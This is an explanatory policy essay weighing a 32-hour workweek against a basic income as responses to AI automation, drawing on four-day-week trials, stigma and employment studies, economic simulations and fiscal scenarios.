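*Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (2026), a review of studies in which pay stayed the same, also found significant improvements in mental health in nine of the eleven studies that measured it. No study found significant harm, although one reported slightly worse health among manual workers.

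The finding is easy to believe, since people would probably enjoy an extra day off on full pay. The size of the effect is less certain, because employees rated their own health and may have wanted the trial to look successful so they could keep the schedule. The comparison group was also only about a tenth of the sample.

The biggest problem is that the companies volunteered. A manager who offers staff a paid day off probably treats them well in other ways too, so Fan and colleagues accept that their results probably overstate the average effect of a four-day week. The comparison companies don't fully solve the problem, because they were interested enough to attend the session but decided against taking part.

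### What the trials measured about output

Fan and colleagues compared wellbeing, not output, at the two groups of companies. There is much less evidence on output, and it comes from the companies themselves.

In a British trial of 61 companies in 2022, revenue rose by 1.4% on average, according to Scientific American's *A Four-Day Workweek Reduces Stress without Hurting Productivity*. British prices were rising by about 10% a year at the time, so the companies may have sold slightly less than before. Fortune (2026) reports on another trial, during which revenue rose by 8% and was 38% higher than a year earlier. A 38% rise is far too large to credit to a day off, so these firms were probably already growing fast. Only some of the companies supplied figures.

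Schor told the software company SAP in an interview that surveys showed productivity up by about 13%. If that means output per hour, it is about half of the 25% needed to maintain output when the working week falls from 40 hours to 32. Each person would produce almost 10% less per week and, with weekly pay unchanged, unit labour cost would rise by nearly 11%.

But people in the 2025 study cut their hours by about five rather than eight. When hours fall from 40 to 35, output per hour has to rise by only 14% to keep total output the same, so a 13% gain is nearly enough. This may explain why the companies were so satisfied with the results. Coming close to breaking even on a 35-hour week is weak evidence that they could do the same at 32. The calculation is rough because it combines two sets of results and the 13% comes from surveys.

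Fewer than 10% of companies had gone back to five days after a year, which suggests that most thought the shorter week worth keeping. Schor describes two ways companies benefited. Offices, marketing firms and other white-collar businesses cut meetings and set aside time for uninterrupted work. Restaurants, health-care companies and charities had less time to save, so they simply gave staff time off and gained from better service and fewer resignations.

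Fewer resignations can save an employer a significant amount, but probably not enough to pay for an extra day off each week. Suppose a restaurant pays each waiter $30,000 a year, loses half its waiters every year and spends $5,000 replacing each one. If resignations fall by half, as they did in the British trial, the restaurant saves $1,250 a year per waiter, but covering the missing day costs $7,500.

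The saving from lower staff turnover would also be smaller under a national law. Staff stay at a company with a four-day week partly because they would have to work five days anywhere else. If every company had a four-day week, they could change jobs without losing the extra day off.

The participants are also not very representative of the American workforce. In Schor's sample, 60% of the organisations had 25 or fewer employees. Most of the workers were salaried, and only about a quarter lacked a degree. The few manufacturers were small specialist firms, and Schor thinks global competition has left most factories with little wasted time to cut.

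Shorter hours may be worth having even if output falls. In the trial that Fortune describes, 42% of employees said they would need a raise of 26% to 50% to return to five days, and 13% said no amount of money would be enough. A fifth day means 25% more work, so a 25% raise would pay for it at their existing hourly rate. More than half therefore valued the day off at more than that rate.

People usually ask for more to give up something they have than they would have paid to get it, so these answers probably overstate the value of a day off. Still, if workers value a day off at $250 and would have produced $200 of output that day, giving them the day off is efficient. But if they keep full pay, they get the $250 benefit and someone else bears the $200 loss.

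### Where the estimate of 35 million workers comes from

If reorganising the office raises hourly output by only 13%, AI might supply the rest of the increase needed for a shorter week. Schor's estimate that 35 million Americans could move to a 32-hour week within a decade rests on this idea. The estimate almost certainly comes from Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023), who published the same figure, as 28% of the workforce, for the British think tank Autonomy.

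Garcia and colleagues started from forecasts of how much large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would raise productivity in different jobs. They assumed that workers would take the whole gain as free time at the same pay. On that assumption, 128 million people, or 71% of the workforce, could cut their hours by at least 10%. A much smaller group, whose productivity would rise more, could cut theirs by 20%.

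The two percentages imply different workforce sizes. If 35 million is 28% of the workforce, the workforce is 125 million, but if 128 million is 71%, it is 180 million. With the larger workforce, 35 million would be only 19%.

Garcia and colleagues also assume that a 10% productivity gain allows a 10% cut in hours. It allows a cut of about 9%, because someone who produces 110 units in 40 hours needs a little over 36 hours to produce 100. The gap widens with larger cuts. A 20% gain allows a week of 33 hours and 20 minutes, and a 32-hour week requires a 25% gain. If they used the same shortcut for the four-day week, they counted some people whose productivity gains would be too small.

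The timetable is also tight. For a matching report on Britain, Autonomy used a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would raise productivity by 1.5% a year, according to Euronews (2023). That compounds to 16% over ten years. At that rate the average worker would need 15 years to gain the 25% required for a four-day week, so only jobs where AI helps much more than average would reach it within a decade.

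The places with the highest shares of those jobs include Washington, D.C., Massachusetts and Washington State, which have a lot of professional and office work. Many of the people who could most easily move to 32 hours are therefore salaried professionals, whom the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act would not cover.

The forecasts date from 2023, and AI has since become far more capable, so the true number could well be higher than 35 million. The estimate is best read as an illustration of what a given productivity gain could make possible, and a government shouldn't plan around it.

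### When income shifts from workers to owners

Automation could also change who has the money to pay for either policy. If firms replace workers with machines, more of the national income goes to the owners of capital, and taxes on wages raise less just as more people need support.

Dynan and colleagues examine what this would do to the US federal budget. They compare four scenarios with official projections that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. They don't say how likely each scenario is.

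| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Jobs are lost and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

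In the last row's scenario, productivity gains are twice as large as in the other scenarios, and GDP ends up 35% higher than it would have been without AI, compared with 16% in the others. Surprisingly, the debt is still no lower than in the two scenarios above it.

The government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that it would collect about 15% of the extra capital income in tax. Half of that income would come from new investments that earn just enough to cover their funding costs, and would be taxed at roughly 10%. The other half would come from existing assets and unusually high profits, and would be taxed at about 28%. The average is 19%, which they reduce to 15% to allow for evasion. If the richest fifth received the extra income as a mixture of wages and capital income, the tax rate would be 25.9%, and debt would fall to 81% of GDP, well below today's level.

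Lower debt may not leave room for a basic income, because much of the improvement is uncertain. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 percentage points of improvement come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. Congress has generally kept taxes and many kinds of spending in line with GDP over long periods, and if it did so again, much of the saving would disappear.

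In the "capital wins" scenario, the extra income after 30 years equals 35% of what GDP would have been without AI. Taxing that income at 15% would raise about 5% of that GDP. A basic income of $1,000 a month costs about 10% of GDP today. If the payment grew in line with the economy without AI, a rough calculation suggests that the 15% tax would cover about half of the cost and a tax of roughly 30% would cover all of it.

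That rate is higher than today's, but many people pay a higher rate on their wages. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment, and that owners could move their capital abroad unless governments acted together. The calculation also describes the end of a 30-year period, and people who lose their jobs in the first ten years would need an income long before then.

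They suggest shorter weeks as a way to open up jobs only in this last scenario. They add that the benefit would depend on whether people with jobs enjoyed their extra free time more than people without jobs enjoyed theirs.

A 32-hour week at full pay would also cost employers in proportion to their wage bills, so the businesses that had replaced most of their workers would pay the least. If a heavily automated warehouse and a care home each bring in $10 million a year, the warehouse might spend $1 million on wages and the care home $6 million. If both have to replace all the lost hours, the shorter week would cost the warehouse $250,000 a year and the care home $1.5 million. A tax on profits could collect more from the warehouse.

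## Stigma and the value of having a job

Dimick expects people to look down on anyone who lives on a basic income without working, but to respect someone with a 32-hour week. Supporters of a basic income reply that a payment everyone receives does not single anyone out. The sociologist David Calnitsky made this case in the Toronto Star, and in *Basic income* (2016) he argued that a basic income would end the routine humiliation of poor people under ordinary welfare.

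Both sides talk about stigma, but the word covers several problems. Suppose software replaces a paralegal. He may feel ashamed when he applies for a benefit. His neighbours may think less of him for not working, even if he never claims anything. He may also miss what the job gave him besides pay, such as companionship, a routine and some standing in the town. That loss comes up in the same arguments, though it isn't strictly stigma.

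With a basic income, a man who loses his job doesn't have to apply for benefits, which removes much of the reason for shame. But the income can't stop his neighbours from judging him or give him something to do during the day. A 32-hour week could prevent all these problems if it saved his job, but otherwise he would be out of work while everyone else in town worked a shorter week.

### Shame in claiming a benefit

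In *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026) surveyed 11,164 Americans in four studies. They separately measured people's own shame, their opinion of recipients and the judgement they expected from others. For example, respondents said how far they agreed that they would be ashamed to receive a particular benefit, or that most people who receive it waste money.

Among people on low incomes, shame was the best predictor of whether they would apply. A one-standard-deviation increase in shame, roughly the difference between an average person and someone more ashamed than five people in six, was associated with a drop of about 19 percentage points in willingness to apply. The same increase in negative views of recipients was associated with a drop of about 12 points, and expected judgement was a weaker predictor. These are correlations, but they suggest that shame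 keeps some people from claiming money they need. Up to half of Americans eligible for benefits don't receive them. An automatic payment would reach these people without an application.

It is harder to show that a universal payment carries less stigma. Respondents attached much less stigma to Social Security, the public pension, than to means-tested benefits. This finding fits the case for basic income, since rich and poor both receive Social Security. But people also earn Social Security by working and paying in, so the finding also fits Dimick's view that the public respects earned benefits.

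To separate the effects of different programme features, Lasky-Fink and colleagues showed 4,000 people pairs of invented programmes and asked which carried more stigma. People chose programmes limited to families of three with incomes of $10,000 or less 4 to 5 percentage points more often than programmes open to families with incomes up to $58,000. They were about 2 percentage points more likely to say they would feel ashamed of receiving unrestricted cash than help in kind. They also said they would feel more ashamed of receiving benefits for up to five years than for up to six months.

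Giving a basic income to everyone should reduce stigma, but paying it as unrestricted cash for life should increase it. Broad eligibility had about twice the effect of cash, so a basic income would probably carry less stigma than welfare does. This is an extrapolation, because even an eligibility limit of $58,000 is very different from having no limit.

### How Mincome compared with welfare

Canada's Mincome experiment tested something closer to a basic income. From 1975 to 1977, every household in the town of Dauphin, Manitoba, could claim a guaranteed income. In 2014 Canadian dollars, a household of four with no earnings got $19,500 a year. The payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, reaching zero when earnings hit $39,000. Mincome was income-tested, but it had no work requirement and treated low-paid workers and unemployed people alike. People applied by post and received cheques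 at home, whereas welfare recipients dealt with caseworkers who could visit unannounced.

Calnitsky (2016), in *More Normal than Welfare*, analysed an August 1976 survey of 407 Mincome recipients in Dauphin, about 65% of the adults then enrolled. He compared their answers with those of 40 Manitobans on ordinary welfare.

| Answer | Mincome recipients | Welfare recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Never felt embarrassed about the programme with people who weren't on it | 92% | 65% |
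| Never had difficulties in the community because of it | 98% | 72% |
| Would join the other programme if it raised their income | 6% | 70% |

Some recipients had strong moral objections to welfare but saw no contradiction in taking Mincome. One man described welfare as "accepting something for nothing" but joined Mincome because it might benefit him at some time. Another answered "I'll suffer instead" when asked about welfare, but said he had joined Mincome because he needed extra money.

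The comparison group was small, and its members were older and more often single parents. Calnitsky partly addresses this by looking separately at Mincome recipients who had previously been on welfare, and most of their answers resembled those of other recipients. A bigger problem is that officials had presented Mincome as a scientific test for the good of all Canadians. About 12% of the people who gave a reason for joining said they wanted to help the research. This reason, which a permanent basic income would not offer, let them take the money without thinking of themselves as needy.

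The Mincome survey is good evidence that the design of a payment can remove most of the shame of claiming it. It is weaker evidence about how neighbours treat people who don't work, because many recipients had jobs and used the money to top up low wages.

Less stigma may also have led more people to stop working. Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner found that labour-force participation fell by a net 11.3% among people who signed up, according to SPON's *Can giving everyone free money reduce the stigma of a guaranteed income?*, a column on a Canadian social-policy site. The fall was slightly larger in Dauphin than among participants scattered elsewhere in Manitoba, whose neighbours couldn't join. Calnitsky and Latner take this as a sign that people find it easier to stop working when everyone around them could take the money too.

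### Paid work compared with cash alone

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) tested whether people are better off with a job than with the same money and no job. They recruited 745 adults in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh who had not worked in the previous two weeks, and randomly assigned their blocks of the camp to one of three groups for eight weeks.

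One group got 450 taka a week, about $5.30, for answering a short weekly survey. A second group earned the same amount on average by working about three days a week. They walked around the block and recorded what their neighbours were doing. The control group got 50 taka for the survey and was given no work.

Work improved a combined measure of mental and social wellbeing by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone improved it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. At the start, 78% of participants in the camp had symptoms of depression. The workers were ten percentage points less likely than the control group to be depressed. When the eight weeks ended, about 70% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. More than half of them would turn down 200 taka for an easy survey in order to keep working.

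What they valued about the job is less clear. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that social contact explained the result, and giving some workers a calendar of their shifts made no difference. The best evidence was about standing in the family. When participants ranked themselves against the family member they most respected, men placed themselves higher if they had work and lower if they got only cash, while women placed themselves higher in both cases. This suggests that men suffered from failing to do what they thought their families expected, which is hard to separate from the effect of being judged by others.

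The experiment shows that even an invented job can be worth more to the worker than its wage. But the refugees were extremely poor, the law barred them from formal employment, and many had little to do all day. Someone with a secure income and regular activities outside work might miss a job much less. The work was also light and lasted only two months, and the researchers warn against applying the result to other places and kinds of work.

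### How many hours are enough

The job in the camp took about two and a half hours a day, or seven and a half hours a week. A British study, *A shorter working week for everyone* by Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, suggests that this may be enough to provide much of the psychological benefit of employment. It used interviews conducted between 2009 and 2018 with about 85,000 people of working age, most of them more than once. It compared each person's answers at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences in personality or background.

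The table shows how much mental health improved, on a scale from 0 to 36, when people without jobs started work. "Inactive" people had been out of the labour force, for instance because they were ill or looking after family.

| Weekly hours in the new job | Unemployed men | Unemployed women | Inactive men | Inactive women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Over 28, up to 32 | 1.73 | 1.21 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
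| Over 36, up to 40 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Among unemployed people, a job of up to eight hours gave men about 60% of the improvement that came with a full-time job, and women about 80%, so the benefit was far from proportional to hours. The main exception is inactive men, for whom no gain was statistically significant. Life satisfaction followed a different pattern. It rose for men even with very short hours, but for women only in jobs of 20 to 24 hours.

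One limit of these estimates is that people may take a job because they have started to feel better, although a check found little sign of this. Senhu Wang, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that insecure jobs and jobs where employers treat staff with disrespect don't bring the same benefits. An app driver who spends whole evenings waiting for fares to get eight hours of paid work a week may gain very little.

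The study gives some support to a 32-hour week, because the benefit was almost the same at 32 hours as at 40. But it also found that people who already had jobs were in general no healthier mentally on shorter hours. This looks inconsistent with the four-day-week trials, in which wellbeing improved. The difference may be partly because staff in the trials kept their full pay. The study also compared people at the same level of job satisfaction, so its results would leave out any benefit that comes from people liking their jobs more when their hours are shorter.

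On these figures, shorter hours improve mental health most when they bring someone without a job into work, so the gain depends on employers hiring to replace the lost hours. The hours that would make 25 new 32-hour jobs could instead make 100 eight-hour jobs, which would give far more people most of the psychological benefit. But the eight-hour jobs would cost employers more in training and administration, and would not pay enough to live on.

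With a basic income, people could afford to work only a day or two a week. The University of Cambridge quotes Kamerāde's argument that if there isn't enough full-time work for everyone, everyone should work much shorter weeks so that they all get the mental-health benefits of a job. But her results also fit Van Parijs's version of job sharing, since a day or two of work a week would be enough to get those benefits. Even that much work gets harder to find as machines take over more of it.

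### Losing a job and choosing to stop

Someone who leaves work voluntarily may fare quite differently from someone whose employer replaces them. In September 2026, Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed what psychologists, sociologists and economists know about people who live without a job or could afford to. Their paper, *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, concludes that choice matters more than whether someone works.

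Unemployment damages mental health and life satisfaction more than the lost income explains, and the harm grows the longer people are out of work. A Danish study of plant closures found that workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die in the year of the layoff, and still 11% more likely 20 years later. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so income support does not prevent all the harm. Day-to-day mood is less affected, perhaps because unemployed people spend more time on things they enjoy.

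Retired people also live without a job, yet over 90% of them in large American surveys are satisfied with their lives. But the wellbeing of the 20% to 30% who feel they had to retire suffers much as unemployed people's does. Mothers at home follow a similar pattern. In one study, those who wanted a job fared worse than all other mothers, including those who worked mainly for the money and would have preferred to stay at home.

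In a German study, the life satisfaction of people who went straight from unemployment to retirement rose significantly, although their income and daily routine hardly changed and they had no more company than before. The main difference was that nobody expected them to have a job any longer. Some of the improvement may also have come from relief at not having to look for one.

This suggests that judgement by others, or the fear of it, accounts for a good part of the harm of unemployment, and that a basic income could help if it made not working as respectable as retirement. But retirement is respectable partly because people think retired workers have earned it, and a 30-year-old on a basic income couldn't claim to have done so.

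Lottery winners come closer to showing what people do when they have money and can choose whether to work. Between 85% and 89% of winners in American and Swedish studies kept working, though some cut their hours or took a few weeks off. Most evidently wanted something from work besides the pay. But they could choose hours and jobs that suited them, and they lived among people who worked.

Chan and colleagues call purely material policies such as basic income "valuable but highly insufficient". Their evidence supports this for people who want a job and can't get one, because money doesn't give them a job. It is less relevant to people who would choose to leave work if they had a basic income. The review also excludes trials of basic income, on the grounds that most participants in them work or need to.

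Other activities can provide some of what people get from a job. Among older people, volunteering for an hour or two a week is associated with better health and a stronger sense of purpose. Healthier and more cheerful people are also more likely to volunteer, so volunteering may not cause all of the difference. Unpaid carers already have plenty of structure and purpose, but they lack money and recognition.

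### What Americans say they want

Poll results on how people judge those who don't work depend heavily on the question. A poll that Chan and colleagues cite found that 67% of Americans think people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, reports a similar attitude in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. He describes a survey in which people preferred a job guarantee to a basic income as a response to job loss.

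When Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters about ways to spend the revenue from a tax on AI companies, 59% supported a basic income and 74% supported a programme to create jobs. The question named AI companies as the source of the money, which probably raised support for every option.

Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked 1,000 people in June to tick every policy they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt to address AI. About 40% ticked a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund "an AI dividend payment to all Americans". It was the most popular choice, but its narrow lead over free retraining (37%) could be due to chance. The poll didn't measure opposition, so the other 60% were not necessarily against the dividend.

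An older Gallup poll found 48% of respondents in favour of a "universal basic income program" and 52% against. Despite the name, the programme in the question was for workers who lose their jobs because of AI, so it was closer to unemployment insurance. Only 46% of supporters, or 22% of all respondents, would have paid higher personal taxes for it.

The American Psychological Association's figure of about 80% for the four-day week measures how workers think they would fare under it, not how many would vote for a law or accept higher prices and smaller raises in exchange. A fair comparison would require asking the same people about both policies and telling them what each would cost.

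### If not working became common

Nearly all this evidence comes from places where most adults of working age have jobs or think they should. In such places, it favours shorter hours over a basic income for people who want to work, provided the shorter week keeps them employed. Having a job may matter less in a town where half the people don't have one.

There is some evidence that unemployment would hurt less if it were widespread. A British study found that unemployment did less psychological harm to people whose partners, other adults at home or people of the same sex in their region were also out of work. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis of 29 studies in which unemployment hurt more in countries with a stronger expectation that people should work. If automation removed jobs widely, the paralegal's neighbours might be out of work too, and would have less reason to judge him.

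The evidence from the refugee camp is a reason not to rely on a change of attitude. Idleness was normal there, and everyone knew that the law kept refugees out of formal jobs, yet a few hours of work still improved people's wellbeing far more than cash. The men may have brought with them from Myanmar the expectation that they should provide for their families. If so, expectations can outlast the jobs they depend on, and the first generation to lose its work would suffer most. It is also possible that people need some useful activity whatever their neighbours think, in which case a change of attitude would never be enough.

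The stigma of not having a job would depend largely on how evenly work disappeared. If AI replaced paralegals and translators but left nurses and electricians at work, people would probably still be expected to have jobs, and those without them would be a minority whom others could look down on. Having a job might even bring more prestige than it does now, because jobs would be scarcer. Sharing the remaining hours would avoid that division, but only among people who could do the work.

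People who work short hours today also feel some need to explain themselves. In interviews reported in *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-being and Mental Health*, they often said they wanted freedom and autonomy. A national 32-hour week would make that explanation unnecessary, because 32 hours would count as a full-time job. Basic income provides no similar label for someone who does no paid work.

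The German retirement study suggests that a government may be able to give people an accepted reason for not working. If unemployed people feel they have earned their free time once they reach pension age, a lower pension age could have the same effect for a displaced worker of 58. It is much harder to see how this would work for a 22-year-old who has never had a job.

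## How the answer depends on the depth of automation, and the case for both

Supporters of a 32-hour week usually imagine machines taking over about a fifth of today's work. If machines took over half of it, or nine-tenths, employers would have to do far more to share out the rest.

### Sharing 80%, 50% or 10% of today's work

Suppose employers still need a share *s* of today's hours, and everyone who now works 40 hours keeps a job. Then

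hours per person = 40 × s

Keeping weekly pay the same multiplies the hourly wage by 1/s. For someone who now earns $20 an hour, or $800 a week:

| Share of hours still needed | Hours per person | Hourly wage that keeps pay at $800 | Weekly pay at the old $20 an hour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | $25 | $640 | $160 |
| 50% | 20 | $40 | $400 | $400 |
| 10% | 4 | $200 | $80 | $720 |

In the first row, pay at the old hourly rate makes up most of the weekly wage. In the last row it makes up a tenth, and the other $720 is in effect a transfer, similar to a basic income except that the employer has to pay it and only the employer's staff receive it.

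The owner of the laundry with 100 staff would be tempted to stop paying full wages for a shorter week. If machines leave 400 hours of work a week, ten people working 40 hours each can do it for $8,000. Keeping all 100 people on four hours each at their full weekly pay costs $80,000. A new laundry with the same machines and ten staff could charge much less per shirt, and the older one would have to lay people off or close.

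Costs per employee make this worse. If insurance, training and administration come to $400 a week for each person, as in the earlier example, they add $10 to the cost of each hour in a 40-hour week and $100 in a four-hour week. Some skills, such as surgery, also need more than four hours of practice a week.

The high hourly wage would also make Senator Cassidy's warning about machines more serious. A machine that does an hour's work for $30 is more expensive than a person who costs $20 an hour, but much cheaper than one who costs $200.

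The table assumes the going rate stays at $20. If the last tenth of the work were essential and few people could do it, employers might bid the wage up to $200, and a four-hour week would need no law to protect pay. That is unlikely in a labour surplus, where ten people would compete for each full-time job.

### A simulation of the French economy

D'Alessandro and colleagues compared the two policies, along with a job guarantee, in a computer model of France. From 2023, the model makes new technologies more likely to raise output per worker sharply. With no policy response, this adds about 1.5 percentage points to unemployment by 2050. It also takes 2.3 points off the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, and adds 0.8% of GDP to the government's deficit.

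They then tried three policies:

- a cut in the full-time week from 35 hours to 30 over five years, with no loss of pay
- a basic income of €5,580 a year (€465 a month) for every adult of working age, which replaces or reduces other benefits
- a job guarantee, under which the government hires up to 300,000 unemployed people a year at the minimum wage for environmental work and services

A wealth tax of up to 5% helps pay for the basic income and the job guarantee. Chance affects which technologies appear, so the researchers ran each scenario 500 times and reported the middle result. The table gives the outcomes for 2050. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has it all.

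| Policy | Unemployment | Gini coefficient | Deficit, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 11.6% | 35.2 | Higher than with the hours cut |
| 30-hour week | 9.6% | 32.5 | Lower than with no policy |
| Basic income | 11.6% | 31.3 | About 6% |
| Job guarantee | 5.6% | 29.0 | About 6% |
| Basic income and 30-hour week | 4.5 points lower than with no policy | 27.5 to 28.5 | 2.3% to 3.7% |
| Job guarantee and 30-hour week | 2.8% to 5.0% | 27.5 to 28.5 | 2.3% to 3.7% |
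| Basic income and job guarantee | 2.8% to 5.0% | 27.5 to 28.5 | 11% |
| All three | 2.8% to 5.0% | 25.9 | 7.3% |

The job guarantee lowers unemployment the most, because the government hires the unemployed. The shorter week reduces unemployment at first, but technology keeps improving after the cut is complete and unemployment rises again, so a government that relied on shorter hours would have to keep reducing them.

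Basic income reduces inequality fastest, partly because of the wealth tax that helps pay for it, which reaches its 5% ceiling by 2027. The 30-hour week on its own includes no wealth tax, so comparing the two policies on inequality is not quite fair.

In the model, combining a basic income with a shorter working week reduces inequality more than either policy alone, and the deficit stays below 4% of GDP. The shorter week moves income from profits to wages and puts more people in work, so the government collects more tax without spending anything extra. The assumption of no extra spending seems optimistic, since the French state would have to cover the hours its own teachers, nurses and police officers no longer worked.

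The model's assumption that demand determines output favours the hours cut in a more basic way. Firms produce whatever customers will buy, and set prices by adding a margin to their average costs. Cutting the week from 35 hours to 30 at full pay raises hourly wages by a sixth. In the model, much of that money returns to firms as spending, so they hire people to work the lost hours. Firms can also respond to higher wages by choosing labour-saving technology, but spending sets the overall level of activity. In practice, firms may shrink instead, as they did in Portugal after the 1996 law.

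The simulation also provides little evidence about deep automation. Unemployment in the model's France would be above 10% in 2050 even without the extra technology, so the policies mostly address unemployment that would exist anyway. The extra technology adds 1.5 points over a quarter of a century, far less than the loss of half of all work.

### Why firms may automate too much

Both policies, as described so far, deal with the consequences of automation and leave its extent unchanged. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask whether firms will automate more than is good for them. In their model, laid-off workers buy less, and most of the lost sales are at companies other than their former employer.

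Suppose ten firms pay each worker $800 a week, and software can do one worker's job for $300. A firm that replaces a worker saves $500 a week. The worker finds no other job and spends $600 a week less on the ten firms' products. All ten share that loss equally, so the firm that made the layoff loses only $60 of sales and gains $440 overall. The other nine lose $540 of sales between them.

Every firm faces the same choice. If all ten replace a worker, each saves $500 but loses $600 in sales, which leaves it $100 worse off than if nobody had automated. But if only one firm kept its worker, it would lose $540 in sales and save nothing. The firms face the same prisoner's dilemma as Ana and Ben.

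With more competitors, each firm bears less of the damage its automation causes, so excessive automation gets worse. A monopolist would bear all the damage and would automate the right amount. In one illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, with many firms and AI that costs 30% as much as a worker, firms automate twice as much as would be best for their joint profits.

A basic income would not change this. Suppose everyone receives $230 a week. The worker spends more than before whether or not she has a job, but laying her off still takes $600 a week out of the firms' sales, and the firm still gains $440 by replacing her. Basic income might make matters slightly worse, because higher spending would attract new firms, and each firm would then bear a smaller share of the loss. Payments that go only to displaced workers would reduce the lost sales. If wage insurance replaced half of her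 lost pay, the layoff would cost the ten firms $300 of sales instead of $600.

A tax on automation changes the firm's decision. The right tax in this example is $540 a week for each job replaced, which equals the harm to the other nine firms. The firm would save $500, lose $60 of sales and pay $540 in tax, so it would keep the worker. If the software cost only $100, the firm would save $700 and replace her despite the tax. This would be the right decision, because the saving would exceed the $600 of total lost sales. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed making people pay for the harm they cause to others.

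Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each policy only by whether it corrects this one distortion, and write that their result on basic income should not be read "as a verdict on all UBI designs." They think a basic income still protects living standards and would work well alongside the tax. They also accept that if displaced workers find new jobs quickly, the effect may be too small to detect. If those workers found better-paid jobs, firms in the model would automate too little, and the remedy would be a subsidy.

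How a government funds the payment also matters. With a 20% tax on wages, the worker takes home $640 from her job, so losing it reduces her spending by less. But the government loses $160 in tax, which it has to find elsewhere. A larger concern is that nobody in the model tries to restore demand. When spending falls in a real economy, governments can cut taxes and central banks can cut interest rates. If they did this reliably, much of the harm to other firms would disappear, and so would much of the case for the tax.

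Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not examine shorter hours, but in the same example, a 32-hour week at full pay could strengthen the incentive to automate. It would raise the cost of 40 hours of work from $800 to $1,000, so replacing those hours with $300 of software would save $700 instead of $500.

### When machines do nearly all the work

When automation is nearly complete, there are hardly any working hours left to share. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys about a dozen policies for an economy in which AI can do every essential task, and shorter hours are not among them.

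They first separate full automation from automation that falls just short of it. As long as people must still do some essential tasks, workers move into those tasks. Human work there is scarce and well paid, and its scarcity limits growth in everything else. The labour share may dip for a time, but it settles well above zero. Once AI can do all the essential tasks, the labour share falls towards zero, and income goes to whoever owns the physical equipment that AI needs, such as computer chips and robots.

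Automating 90% of tasks could lead to a very different economy from automating all of them. With 10% of tasks left, wages might still support most people, provided they could do the remaining work. With full automation, a law about wages or hours would have almost no effect because there would be almost no paid work to regulate.

Basic income could still work in the second economy if it were funded by taxes on capital, since little else would remain to tax, and if the payment rose with capital income. Suppose a country with an average income of $60,000 pays a basic income of $12,000 a year and never raises the payment. If the economy grows by 10% a year, average income reaches about $156,000 after ten years, and the payment falls from 20% of average income to about 8%.

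The main alternative is universal basic capital, under which everyone holds an equal stake in the country's businesses and receives the income from it. The stake grows with the economy, so it needs no formula to keep up. Growiec and colleagues point out that people must not be able to trade their stakes, because ownership would then become concentrated again. Ownership of publicly traded shares in the United States is now very concentrated, with a Gini coefficient above 90.

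The survey is a guide to which policies could work in principle. It leaves out how markets and households would respond, does not estimate how large a payment a country could afford, and assumes that people stay in control of the AI.

For many countries, the owners of the AI are abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as Britain that pays licence fees to foreign AI companies. The profit in those fees is about an eighth of national output in the main version of the model, and could be much more if AI did whole jobs. Corporate taxes and taxes on robots or AI use capture little of this profit, and a wealth tax on residents captures none. The government can tax it through AI companies' sales within the country, or through the fees as they leave. When the model's government promises a basic income on too narrow a tax base, its debt grows out of control.

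### The case for combining them

Each policy covers part of what the other leaves out, which is one reason to adopt both. A basic income can cover some of the gap in the first table, leaving less for the employer to pay.

Suppose taxes on capital fund a basic income of $1,000 a month, or about $231 a week. Someone paid $20 an hour who cuts her week from 40 hours to 32 earns $640 and has $871 in total, more than the $800 she had before. Her employer pays no more per hour. If a 20% tax on everyone's income funded the payment instead, she would have $743, so she would give up $57 a week for the extra day off.

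At 20 hours a week, her wage and the capital-funded payment come to $631. To get back to $800, she would need an hourly wage of about $28.50, or $40 without the payment. At four hours a week she would have only $311, and the basic income would have to be more than $37,000 a year to close the gap. The job would then matter mainly for its benefits other than money. The British study of mental health suggests that even a few hours of work a week might provide many of those benefits.

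André Gorz's "second cheque" worked in much the same way, and he came to support both policies. Other supporters of shorter hours are more cautious about basic income. Skidelsky mentions it mainly as a way to recognise the value of looking after children and elderly people. He instead pairs shorter hours with a job guarantee that pays at least the national living wage, which in 2019 was about £300 for a full-time week, roughly four times the standard unemployment benefit. He argues that workers who can always get another job can bargain more effectively for shorter hours and have less reason to resist new machines.

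He also accepts that shorter hours are difficult for low-paid workers, self-employed people, small businesses and hospitals that depend on nurses, so he opposes a single national limit. He would start with a 35-hour week in the public sector, phased in over ten years.

A basic income would help with most of that list, though not with the shortage of nurses. It would make up some of the pay that a low-paid worker loses when her hours are cut, and it would reach self-employed people directly. A small firm could shorten its week without raising hourly pay as much.

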